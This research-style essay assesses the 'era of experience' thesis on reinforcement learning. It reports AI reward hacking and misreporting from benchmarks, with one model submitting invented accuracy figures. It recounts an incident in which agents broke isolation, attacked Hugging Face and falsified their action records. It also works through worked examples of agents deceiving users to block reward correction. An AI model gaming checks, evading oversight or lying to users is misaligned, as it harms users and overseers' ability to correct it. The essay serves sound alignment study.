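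Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. According to Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, Yuan and others trained a model to apply two functions separately and found that RL could teach it to apply one to the result of the other. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar result when the model had mastered the parts. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model that could do each calculation alone did not improve with RL on chains of three to five calculations unless it had first seen worked examples of chains of two.

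Qu offers a plausible explanation for these results. RL's effect depends on whether the model has the component skills and whether it produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts. If it has the skills and sometimes succeeds, RL makes success more frequent. If it has the skills but never combines them, it needs a few examples, easier versions or partial credit before RL can start. If it lacks a skill, it must learn that skill first. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some that could perform every step reliably learned nothing from RL because they never completed a whole solution. After a little training on combining steps, they began to learn.

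How the model was prepared may also matter. Qu reports that Bansal and others (2026) applied RL directly to unfinished pretrained models, which then improved both with one attempt and with many. The usual supervised training followed by RL mainly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), RL was reported to have increased what about a third of the mathematical systems it reviewed could solve with many attempts.

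These experiments used small models and modest amounts of RL. Epoch AI maintains that larger-scale RL lets models do tasks they could not have done before, even with unlimited extra computing at answer time. This would strongly support Silver and Sutton, but the developers with the largest runs have not released the comparisons between pretrained and finished models that could show how often it happens. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RL, or interaction over many turns, would change their result.

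### Learning from users and from consequences

Once a model is in use, its users can supply both tasks and feedback. Cursor trains its coding model on such feedback. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. This cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day.

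In a comparison between groups of users, edits by the updated Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often. Users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The gains are small, and these are the company's own figures, without baselines or margins of error. But they come from real work, unlike many benchmark scores.

Cursor turned to live training because people are harder to imitate than computers. A simulated environment can reproduce the computer on which the model runs commands, but the real environment also includes the person who gives the model instructions and reacts to its edits. Developers can ask a language model to play the user, as in *UserRL* (2025), but then errors in the imitation affect the training. The agents in that project also needed supervised examples before RL could improve them.

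Some of Cursor's signals are better grounded than others. An edit that is still in the code later has had to work with the rest of the program and satisfy the person who maintains it. A quicker signal is whether a programmer accepts a suggested line. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reconstruction of this kind of training, counts pressing the Tab key as success and doing anything else, or nothing for ten seconds, as failure. The programmer usually presses Tab before running the code, so the signal is a prejudgement by the person who will use the result.

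Live training also meets Sutton's stricter standard for learning, since the weights change in response to what happens during use. Unlike in Sutton's design, Cursor collects large batches of data from many users and updates one shared model, so a programmer's agent doesn't spend months learning from her alone.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta tried to train a model on ordinary conversations, using a collection of more than a million that people had with ChatGPT. Users repeated a request with a correction or complaint in 26.5% of their messages and expressed praise in only 1.25%. The researchers had a model rewrite its answer in response to the complaint, then trained it to prefer the rewritten version. In a second method, they summarised each user's preferences from earlier conversations, generated 64 answers to a request, and trained the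 model to prefer the answer that a reward model scored highest for that user.

Both methods worked well by the researchers' measures. Training on rewrites raised the share of cases in which a judging model preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones from 32.5% to 52.0%. The second method raised the score on AlpacaEval, a standard test of following instructions, from 20.9% to 77.9%. But a version whose reward model ignored individual users scored 77.0%, so the users' histories added little to that score. They helped more with personalisation, where the difference was 8.3 points.

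The data was also less like experience than the title suggests. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues replaced its answers with new ones from the Llama model they were training, so a user's complaint could refer to an answer Llama had never given. The dataset was fixed, and the feedback was so noisy that training on rewrites gained only 2.5 points without filtering, compared with 23.4 with it. A separate experiment on mathematics used simulated users who pointed out mistakes. It raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests, whose questions all had right answers, from 26.5% to 31.8%. The gains included science questions outside the training material.

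An agent can also learn from the results of its actions without anyone scoring them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, began with recordings of experts doing tasks such as buying a product online. At each step, the agent tried several actions that the expert had not taken and recorded what happened, such as an error message after it entered an invalid date. In one version, the model trained to predict these results, and in another it trained on its own explanations of why the expert's choice was better. It then also learned from the expert's actions. The table gives the success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model.

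| Task | Copying experts only | With predicting results | With explaining choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Simulated science experiments | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Planning a trip | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Shopping on a simulated website | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Using realistic websites | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The agent therefore learned something from the results of its own actions that it had not learned from the expert recordings, and it did so without any reward. On the shopping website, an agent that learned from its own actions did better with an eighth of the expert recordings than one that copied all of them, though it still needed some. When the researchers later applied RL on three of the tasks, agents that had learned from the results of their actions ended up performing better than those that had only copied experts.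 Applying RL to the model without any of this earlier training gave the worst results on every task, and training was unstable.

### Two ways to read the evidence

One can read these developments as the era of experience arriving much as Silver and Sutton predicted. Developers have put more of their additional computing power into RL, which has produced most of the recent gains in mathematics and programming. A single task can generate millions of tokens of a model's own attempts, agents now act on code and websites, and at least one company updates its model from users' reactions several times a day. Their claim also allows for starting from human data, so pretraining does not disqualify today's language models.

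Another interpretation is that developers still start from human data and add practice to it. Every one of these models learned its language and most of its knowledge from people. Human experts write the tasks and decide what counts as success, and the usual supervised examples come from people or from models that learned from them. Most attempts are short episodes, after which the environment resets, and most models' weights stay fixed after release. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, thinks the abilities of such models will reach a ceiling as long as they can't learn directly from live data, according to The Decoder. Karpathy has said he is "bullish on environments" but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically", Dataconomy reports.

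RL can produce most of a recent improvement that pretraining largely made possible. R1-Zero's large gain in contest mathematics came from RL, but it could write correct solutions for RL to reward only because it was pretrained. The Era of Experience has predicted the source of current gains well in fields where answers can be checked reliably, but its description of agents that learn for years from their own streams of experience fits almost nothing that developers sell today.

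Developers also have no equivalent of self-play, which kept giving AlphaGo Zero harder games without human help. Language models can write variations on problems, and RL on varied tasks enables them to solve harder ones. But suppliers told Barber and Denain that they were held back by the difficulty of managing enough people to write good tasks.

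## Whether grounded rewards can be steered

Developers of language models already correct flawed rewards by hand, rewriting a grader whenever a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Silver and Sutton want to build this correction into the agent by letting a user's feedback keep adjusting the neural network that computes its reward. Their claim that rewards can be steered depends on this still working when the agent is much more capable than the user.

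### Two nested objectives

Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. In symbols, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

r_w(x₁) + γ·r_w(x₂) + γ²·r_w(x₃) + …

and the outer process looks for the weights w that maximise

F(π_w).

Here x₁ is everything the reward network receives about the user and her environment in the first week, w denotes the network's weights, and r_w is the reward it computes from x₁. The policy the agent learns under those weights is π_w, and F is the user's feedback on the results, such as how satisfied she is.

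For example, if a user asked to "improve my fitness", the reward would combine their heart rate, sleep and steps. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat the network as a weighted sum of these signals, each scored by how much it improves in a week. The figures in the table are invented.

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward with weights 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | Reward with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Her rating |
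|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs late in the evening | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3 out of 10 |
| Morning training and an earlier bedtime | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 9 out of 10 |

The network starts with most of its weight on steps, so the agent recommends evening runs. After a month the user is exhausted and rates the plan 3 out of 10, without having to work out what was wrong with the reward. The outer process then moves weight from steps to sleep, so morning training earns more reward and the agent recommends that instead.

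In this scheme, a little user feedback directs a lot of learning, as Silver and Sutton want. If the assistant reads a user's heart rate every minute and she rates the assistant once a month, it gets about 43,000 readings for each rating. But twelve ratings a year can't train a neural network with thousands of weights. The network would have to learn from many users at once or start from a model already trained on what people usually mean by fitness. The second option would bring human data back in.

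### Byrnes's critique

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on how to give RL agents acceptable goals, accepts most of the forecast. He agrees that future AI will rely on RL far more than language models do, but he argues that the paper's plan would produce an agent that cooperates only as long as cooperation benefits it.

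Byrnes mainly objects to the choices open to the reward network. He imagines a user with a "good" button and a "bad" button, whose presses set the weights on 100 signals, though he isn't certain that this is what Silver and Sutton mean. A clever way of choosing between settings doesn't help if a strong agent would behave badly under all of them, a situation he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit".

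An extension of the fitness example shows how this might happen. Byrnes imagines an agent that drugs the user to make her sleep longer and attaches her step tracker to a paint shaker. If the agent also gives her a drug that slows her heart, this plan might score 3 for heart rate, 3 for sleep and 5 for steps. These scores are higher than those of both honest plans on every signal, so the plan earns the highest reward whatever positive weights the network uses.

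A neural network can compute more than a weighted sum, however, and Silver and Sutton would also give it the agent's interactions with the user as input. If she complains that her tracker is on a paint shaker, the network can learn to give that plan a low reward. Byrnes answers that the agent can fake or force any signal that goes into the reward, including her feedback, for example by threatening her. According to a footnote in the essay, user feedback could also be seen as the agent's single overall objective, in which case there would be no higher objective to correct it.

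How serious this is depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that only sends messages can't drug anyone, and most people can tell whether they feel fitter. Byrnes's examples become realistic when an agent controls money, machines or other people. To support the claim that every such reward is exploitable, he gives examples and challenges readers to write down one that isn't, but this isn't a proof. He also thinks that a suitable reward function probably exists, since some people are both capable and kind, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

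Byrnes next objects that an agent plans with its value function, the learned estimate of future reward, rather than with the reward itself, and the two can differ in unfamiliar situations. He gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they judge taking it to be a bad plan, even though it would be rewarding. Some alcoholics also take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward. An RL agent might likewise change its reward in a way its programmers didn't want.

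Continual learning reduces this problem. If the assistant wrongly expects a user with a sprained ankle to benefit from walking, one bad week will correct the estimate. But continual learning can't correct errors in time when a plan is hard to undo, such as the assistant copying itself to another computer, because the reward arrives after the harm. This part of the argument holds, but it shows only that such errors are possible, not how often they would favour dangerous plans.

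The most important objection is that developers may lose the ability to correct agents. Developers now train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time and then fail suddenly, once agents plan well enough to treat correction as another obstacle.

Suppose the agent can foresee that the user will complain after four weeks of evening runs and that the network will then change. With the invented figures and the original weights, a year with the correction is worth 4 × 2.3 + 48 × 1.4 = 76.4. If the agent talks her out of complaining, perhaps by telling her that exhaustion is a sign of progress, the year is worth 52 × 2.3 = 119.6. An agent that looks a year ahead therefore has an incentive to talk her out of it, while one that looks only four weeks ahead gains nothing by doing so.

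If the new weights instead determine the reward after the correction, a corrected year is worth 95.6, and the agent gains 24 by preventing the complaint. A designer could remove that gain by adding 0.5 to the reward in each of the 48 weeks after a correction. But with a larger bonus, the agent would get more reward by provoking complaints, and the right bonus depends on everything the agent could do. Silver and Sutton don't discuss how an agent should value a change to its own reward. The world model they propose would make the problem worse, because it predicts what the user will say next.

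### Distress signals and paperclips

Sutton and Byrnes exchanged replies on X after the critique appeared. Silver had already defended the plan on Google DeepMind's podcast, in a passage that Byrnes quotes. Silver used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up the whole world doing so. He argued that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress as the paperclips piled up and start to optimise for something else. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much research remained.

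The essay makes the same argument more cautiously. Silver and Sutton write that trial and error can "often" correct a misaligned reward, and compare this to managers who change a target when staff start gaming it. The comparison is fair for today's agents, but managers can change a target because their staff usually can't stop them. Byrnes's objection is about an agent that could stop the people trying to change its reward.

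For distress to stop the paperclip machine, people must notice the harm while it is still small, and the reward must change faster than the harm grows. If the machine doubled its output every week and complaints took eight weeks to change the reward, it would be making 256 times as many paperclips by then. Some harms cause no distress at first, as with the tutor who satisfies a student but teaches her little. Silver's argument therefore works for visible, gradual harms from an agent that doesn't interfere with the signals. His phrase "overall goal" assumes part of what he needs to show, because the machine's goal would be human measurements of well-being, and the dispute is about whether those are close enough to well-being itself.

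One commenter on the critique thought that developers would probably have to solve reward hacking before building extremely capable systems, and that solving it would give them tools for alignment. Byrnes replied that he expected ordinary correction to keep working on language models. He regarded the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model as a minor flaw that companies would fix very soon. Later tests show that companies have not yet fixed it in general.

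### How often models cheat

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 language models jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and making programs faster. Each job could be done honestly or by a shortcut. A hidden check decided whether the answer was right, and a separate program searched the record of the model's actions for cheating. In one job, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, found that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted invented figures with an empty file.

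The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, for four of the models. The harder versions took more work to solve honestly but had the same shortcuts.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The comparison between the DeepSeek models is the most relevant to the thesis. V3 and R1-Zero have the same design and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mostly on examples and R1-Zero's on rewards. Thaman points out that their later training also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of RL. At OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the models that relied more on RL for reasoning also cheated more. But many of them were also better at the tasks, and a more able model may simply find more shortcuts.

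All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions, where an honest solution typically took 23 actions instead of 12. Cheating also rose sharply on the fifth step of a job, the first whose result the model couldn't check for itself. This is a bad sign for agents that are supposed to exceed human ability, since their honest work will be hard and people will struggle to check it. But when Thaman restricted access to files and tightened the checks, cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, and the models solved about as many tasks as before.

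*BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found much more cheating. Of the seven agents it tested, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, 76.1%. Five of the seven had rates above 50%. The two benchmarks define cheating differently, so neither gives a general rate for everyday use. In half of the *BAITBENCH* runs, the instructions told the model not to rely on methods that would fail to generalise, but this didn't reliably reduce cheating. A user who says clearly what she wants may therefore not get it if a shortcut earns more reward.

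She may also not say it clearly. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of coding agents, found far more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, though only nine problems were ambiguous. It found no significant trend over time, but its results don't rule out that cheating was moving to harder tasks. A request like "improve my fitness" is much vaguer than a programming exercise.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports the most worrying result for agents that learn in a long stream. Models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory that carried over, and could cheat by finding the hidden answer. Two of the five models never did. The other three often needed several games to discover how, but once they had cheated, they almost always did it again. Under the essay's broad definition of learning, these three had learned from experience to cheat. The same kind of memory that would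 let a health assistant improve over months also preserved the cheat.

Cheating may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Thaman summarises a 2025 study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained a model with RL in coding environments where it learned to hack its reward. In some of their tests, the model also behaved deceptively and took actions resembling sabotage in other settings. Some countermeasures reduced these effects. If the finding holds more widely, correcting the reward for one task might not undo what the model had learned from exploiting it. Because this was a language model, the experiment can't show whether an agent trained without human text would generalise in the same way.

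### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during internal tests of their ability to attack software, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked.

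OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training rewards. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received a positive reward, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more frequent during the training runs for the model most responsible for the attack.

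That reward was grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, since it came from testing what the agent produced and didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's method. The test was accurate, because the copy did behave like the original, but it rewarded the wrong thing because nobody had foreseen copying. A person who had watched the agent work could have marked it down. The essay treats human prejudgement mainly as a limit on agents, but such judgement can sometimes catch problems that a measured outcome misses.

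The warning signs also bear on the plan to correct rewards by trial and error. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team saw in late May that agents were communicating and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the model and others derived from it. It also delayed its most advanced RL training runs. People could still correct the system, as Silver and Sutton would expect, but by the time they did, about two months after the first signs, another company had been harmed.

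Some agents also tried to avoid being caught, which is close to what Byrnes predicted. They believed that the automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating, so they worked on ways to falsify that record. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. The scorer didn't actually make this check. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers. The incident shows agents planning around a test of their work, but not around people who want to change their goals.

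The evidence has other limits that matter as much for the thesis. These models learned first from human text, including a lot about cheating, hacking and avoiding detection, and nobody has measured how much of the behaviour came from that text and how much from RL. METR didn't examine earlier incidents in training, so the evidence about rewards comes from OpenAI alone. An agent without pretraining would have no such examples, but it would also lack the imitation of people that Byrnes credits for the kindness of present models. OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier, caused partly by impossible tasks and unusually long runs. Its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it tested them with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Those controls are separate from the reward, so this result is better evidence for limiting what an agent may do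 than for steering it by reward.

### Rewarding only the next step

Byrnes's objection to correction depends on an agent that plans far ahead, so one answer is to stop rewarding the agent for planning that way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed such a method in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, is among those Silver and Sutton thank for comments on their essay.

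Ordinary RL favours an action for all the reward that follows it. MONA trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens. The agent can still take part in long projects, but only through steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

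In one of the experiments, a Gemini model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second reward easy to get. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests it had never seen. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward and wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues gave both versions the same rewards and changed only how far ahead the training optimized.

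Another experiment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality, then decide using only that summary. The version trained with ordinary RL learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities, and its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers altered the nationality on an application.

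Farquhar and colleagues built these small tasks to bring out the problem, and the ones with language models had only two steps. They prompted the programming model to start out as a bad programmer because it was already too good at the task. The experiments show that the method can work, but not how large its drawbacks would be on long, difficult jobs.

The health assistant example that introduced RL illustrates that drawback. The gym was worth −1 in the first week and the podcast 0.3, but the gym's benefits came later. With MONA, the assistant would recommend the gym only if the overseer valued its later benefits at least 1.3 points above the podcast's. A doctor would probably do so. But if doctors doubted a treatment that works, their approval would be too low for the assistant ever to learn to recommend it. Silver and Sutton want learning from experience to remove this limit. Farquhar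 and colleagues accept it, writing that AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players, would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

Basing approval partly on outcomes would recover some of that ability, but it can bring the cheating back. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the trained model again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of compromises, from an overseer who predicts the effects of an action to one who waits for the result. As approval depends more on outcomes, the agent can find more strategies that nobody foresaw, but people have less assurance that those strategies are safe. An overseer could still learn from separate clinical trials and approve more treatments over time, but the agent would then improve only as fast as human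 understanding did.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheats that take a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. An agent could still try to persuade the overseer that a bad step is a good one. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they prefer closer monitoring.

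Byrnes finds MONA too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that general intelligence probably requires long-term goals, but he disagrees with them about whether anyone knows how to make such goals safe. Researchers could test this on a small scale by training agents with the two-level reward in a simulated world with simulated users. They would measure the users' real welfare separately and then lengthen the agents' planning horizon. If Silver and Sutton are right, feedback will keep welfare and reward rising together. If Byrnes is right, the two will rise together at first, then diverge once the agents can predict and influence the feedback.

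## Does learning in the real world force an agent to model people?

Silver's answer to the paperclip problem depends on an agent that notices people's distress, and Byrnes's objection concerns an agent that talks people out of complaining. Both agents would have to know something about people. A language model learns this from human text before it acts. An agent that learned only from experience would have to discover it, and how much it discovered would depend on its tasks.

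### From noise to minds

A model of humans is internal information that lets a system predict what people will do, believe or want. The table lists levels of such information, from least to most, for an agent that controls the heating in an occupied room.

| Grade | What the agent has learned | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise | How often things go wrong, whatever the cause | Heating to 24 degrees fails on some evenings |
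| Behaviour | What people do in given circumstances | The occupant often opens the window on mild evenings |
| Response to the agent | How people's behaviour changes with the agent's actions | She opens it less often after a message asking her not to |
| Beliefs and goals | What people think and want, from which their behaviour follows | She thinks the outdoor air is fresh and wants to sleep well |

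An agent can learn a person's behaviour by watching her for enough evenings. To learn how she responds to messages, it generally has to send some, because it can't learn what a message would do from evenings without any. Her beliefs and goals never appear in the data, so the agent has to infer them from what she does and says.

An agent can learn a person's behaviour as if it were noise. If it has learned that "24 degrees fails on 30% of evenings", that number may exactly match the occupant's habit, even if the agent has no information that a person is involved. The number becomes a model of her once it varies with facts about her, such as whether she is at home.

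### Why a general agent needs a world model

The best theoretical argument that agents must learn such things comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that an agent which can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict how its environment responds to its actions, however its developers trained it. The proof assumes the following:

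- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the current one completely.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent always does the same thing when it has the same goal and the same history.
- For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

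A goal here is a sequence of states to reach, either eventually or at the very next step, and the agent may be offered alternatives joined by "or". Write P for the true chance that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ for the estimate that an observer can work out from the agent's choices alone. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent bets. In the heated room, the agent could have a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a green button now and succeed if the window opens on at most k of the next 100 evenings when the agent heats the room to 24 degrees. Or it can press a red button and succeed if the window opens on more than k of them. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. If the occupant opens the window 30% of the time, the agent presses red for every k up to 29 and green from 30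 onwards. The observer can infer the 30% from the value of k at which the agent switches, so the agent must have had information equivalent to that figure, even if it doesn't store the number explicitly.

The bound tightens as goals get longer. If the true chance is 0.4 and an agent succeeds 90% as often as the best possible one, its choices on goals of 10 steps are enough to estimate the chance to within 0.24. The margin falls to 0.07 with 100 steps and 0.02 with 1,000. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best, the margin is 0.22 on goals of 100 steps. The agent doesn't have to master every goal, since the proof uses only n of them.

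Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption about competence. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A person who affects the state is part of the environment, although the theorem doesn't mention people. If the state records whether the window is open, a sufficiently general agent must know how likely the window is to open after each of its actions, which means it has a model of the occupant's response. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) goes further, arguing that, in principle, an agent with a strong world model should also have theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, because other minds are part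 of the same world. The theorem can't support that claim on its own because it assumes that the agent sees the whole state, and an agent can't see people's beliefs.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed this assumption. Its proof covers agents that see only part of the state, and agents that act partly at random, provided they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. Oddly, as Cifuentes points out, the goals still refer to the hidden state, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent no longer has to know the underlying world.

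An agent that was good at many goals like "make the occupant believe that the air outside is polluted" would have to know how the occupant's beliefs change, because such goals are about a hidden state. "Keep the window shut" is about something a sensor can detect. The rewards that Silver and Sutton propose, such as heart rate, exam results and a user's reports, are all observations too. The theorems therefore give good reason to expect agents that predict these signals, but much less reason to expect agents that represent the thoughts behind them.

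People also break the other assumptions. An occupant who has caught the agent in a lie won't react to its next message as she did before, so the chances of each outcome change. If she moves out, no action brings her back. Richens and colleagues think an agent would probably need even more knowledge in more realistic environments, but they haven't proved it. Cifuentes warns that penalising an agent for taking too long might make the result false.

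Rare reactions are another gap. If the occupant responds to a certain message by calling the police one time in a thousand, the bound for 100-step goals and a 90% agent is 0.005, five times the chance of that reaction. An agent could therefore be very capable and still have no information about it.

Richens and colleagues' result does not apply to *myopic* agents, which aim only at the state that immediately follows their action. They proved that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the size of any probability, because it only has to pick the action most likely to succeed, whether that action succeeds 90% of the time or 2%.

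### Knowing only what affects the reward

A capable agent with a narrow job can get by with much less than a full world model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much less, and Silver was one of the co-authors. An agent that plans with a model uses it to calculate

expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next situation

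for the policies it is considering. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this sum comes out the same under both in every situation. The agent can then use either model, and one of them may be badly wrong about everything that doesn't affect the sum.

The set of adequate models shrinks as the agent has to evaluate more policies and more value functions. In an environment with 10 situations and 2 actions, a complete model has 180 independent probabilities. Suppose the agent's policies together cover both actions. If the agent needs correct sums for five unrelated value functions, the adequate models can still differ from one another in up to 100 independent ways. If it needs them for ten, only the true model is adequate.

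In small test problems, such as moving through four rooms or balancing a pole, Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models were small. The researchers describe MuZero's learned models of its games as an application of the same principle. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) criticizes ordinary model learning because it may devote effort to irrelevant aspects of the environment.

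The two theories agree more than they seem to, because they consider different agents. Richens and colleagues consider an agent with so many goals that almost everything affects one of them. Grimm and colleagues show what an agent with few goals can leave out of its model. For an agent that works around people, the practical question is which facts about them change its best action.

### The room with a window

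Suppose that heating the room to 24 degrees earns the agent a reward of 10, unless the occupant opens the window, in which case it earns 0. Heating to 21 degrees earns 6 whatever she does. If she opens the window with probability p, heating to 24 earns 10(1 − p) on average, which is more than 6 only when p is below 0.4.

If p, the chance that the window is opened, is really 0.39, an agent that estimates it at 0.05 will still correctly choose 24 degrees. An agent that estimates it at 0.41 will choose 21 and lose a tenth of a point per evening. A competent agent therefore needs to encode only whether p is above or below 0.4, and nothing about the occupant's beliefs. For the same p, its best choice is the same whether the occupant opens the window to cool down or to smoke, or the wind blows it open because the latch is broken.

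A myopic agent can still need to know something about people when its reward comes in different sizes. This decision takes only one step, but the certain 6 gives the agent a fixed reward to compare against. The theorem's goals provide no such comparison because they count only as reached or missed, so its exemption for myopic agents doesn't apply here.

Adding goals forces the agent to know more. If the reward for 21 degrees can be any whole number from 1 to 9, depending on the price of gas, the best choice changes at a different value of p for each reward, from 0.9 down to 0.1. An agent that always chooses correctly must therefore know p to within a tenth. If p also depends on the weather, the day of the week and whether the occupant has guests, the agent must know it that precisely for every combination. It is then predicting her behaviour, though it still doesn't need to know the reasons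 for it.

### An occupant who reads messages

Now the agent can send messages to the occupant. Without a message, she opens the window on half of all evenings. The table shows the effect of two messages on how often she does so.

| What the agent does | Chance she opens the window | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Heat to 21 degrees | Doesn't matter | 6 |
| Heat to 24, no message | 0.5 | 5 |
| Heat to 24 and ask her to keep the window shut | 0.2 | 8 |
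| Heat to 24 and tell her, falsely, that the air outside is polluted | 0.1 | 9 |

An agent that can't send messages should heat to 21 degrees. If it can send them, it should heat to 24, but only if it has learned what each message does. It then needs a separate probability for every message it might send, rather than just one. Together, these probabilities are a model of her response, and according to that model, lying works best.

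The agent needs to model her in more detail if its goal covers many evenings. Suppose she has a 50% chance of discovering each lie, after which she ignores all messages and the agent can earn at most 6 an evening. On the last evening, a lie is worth 9 and an honest request 8, so the agent should lie. With two evenings left, lying on both is worth 9 + (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6) = 16.5, while an honest request followed by a lie is worth 8 + 9 = 17. Honesty's advantage grows with the number of evenings left, so the agent should lie only on the last.

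To choose correctly, the agent has to track whether she still heeds its messages. No sensor shows this, so the agent must infer it from what she has done since each message. It must also account for the risk that lying will make her stop heeding them. Its memory now represents one of her mental states, her trust. But this record can be very crude. A note that messages have stopped working would be enough, without any representation of what she thinks about pollution or why she is angry.

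Representing her beliefs would save the agent trials. With 50 messages and 20 of her habits to influence, it would otherwise have 1,000 separate responses to learn. At one trial a day, trying each once would take 2.7 years, and a single trial is weak evidence. If the agent instead represented that she now thinks the air is polluted and that she wants to stay healthy, it could predict that she will keep the window shut, skip her run and perhaps buy a mask, without having tried any of the messages on those habits. Neither theorem requires the agent to represent beliefs, but trials with people are slow, so an agent that learns from them gains more from this shortcut than one that plays millions of games.

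### Driving without human examples

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the most striking experiment on learning to deal with people without human data. The researchers trained a driving policy entirely in simulation, where it shared the roads with copies of itself. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics chips. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres and included no human driving.

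The driving system in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* did better than the best earlier systems when tested in recordings of real traffic. The paper also reports that the system's driving looked realistic compared with people's, and that in simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

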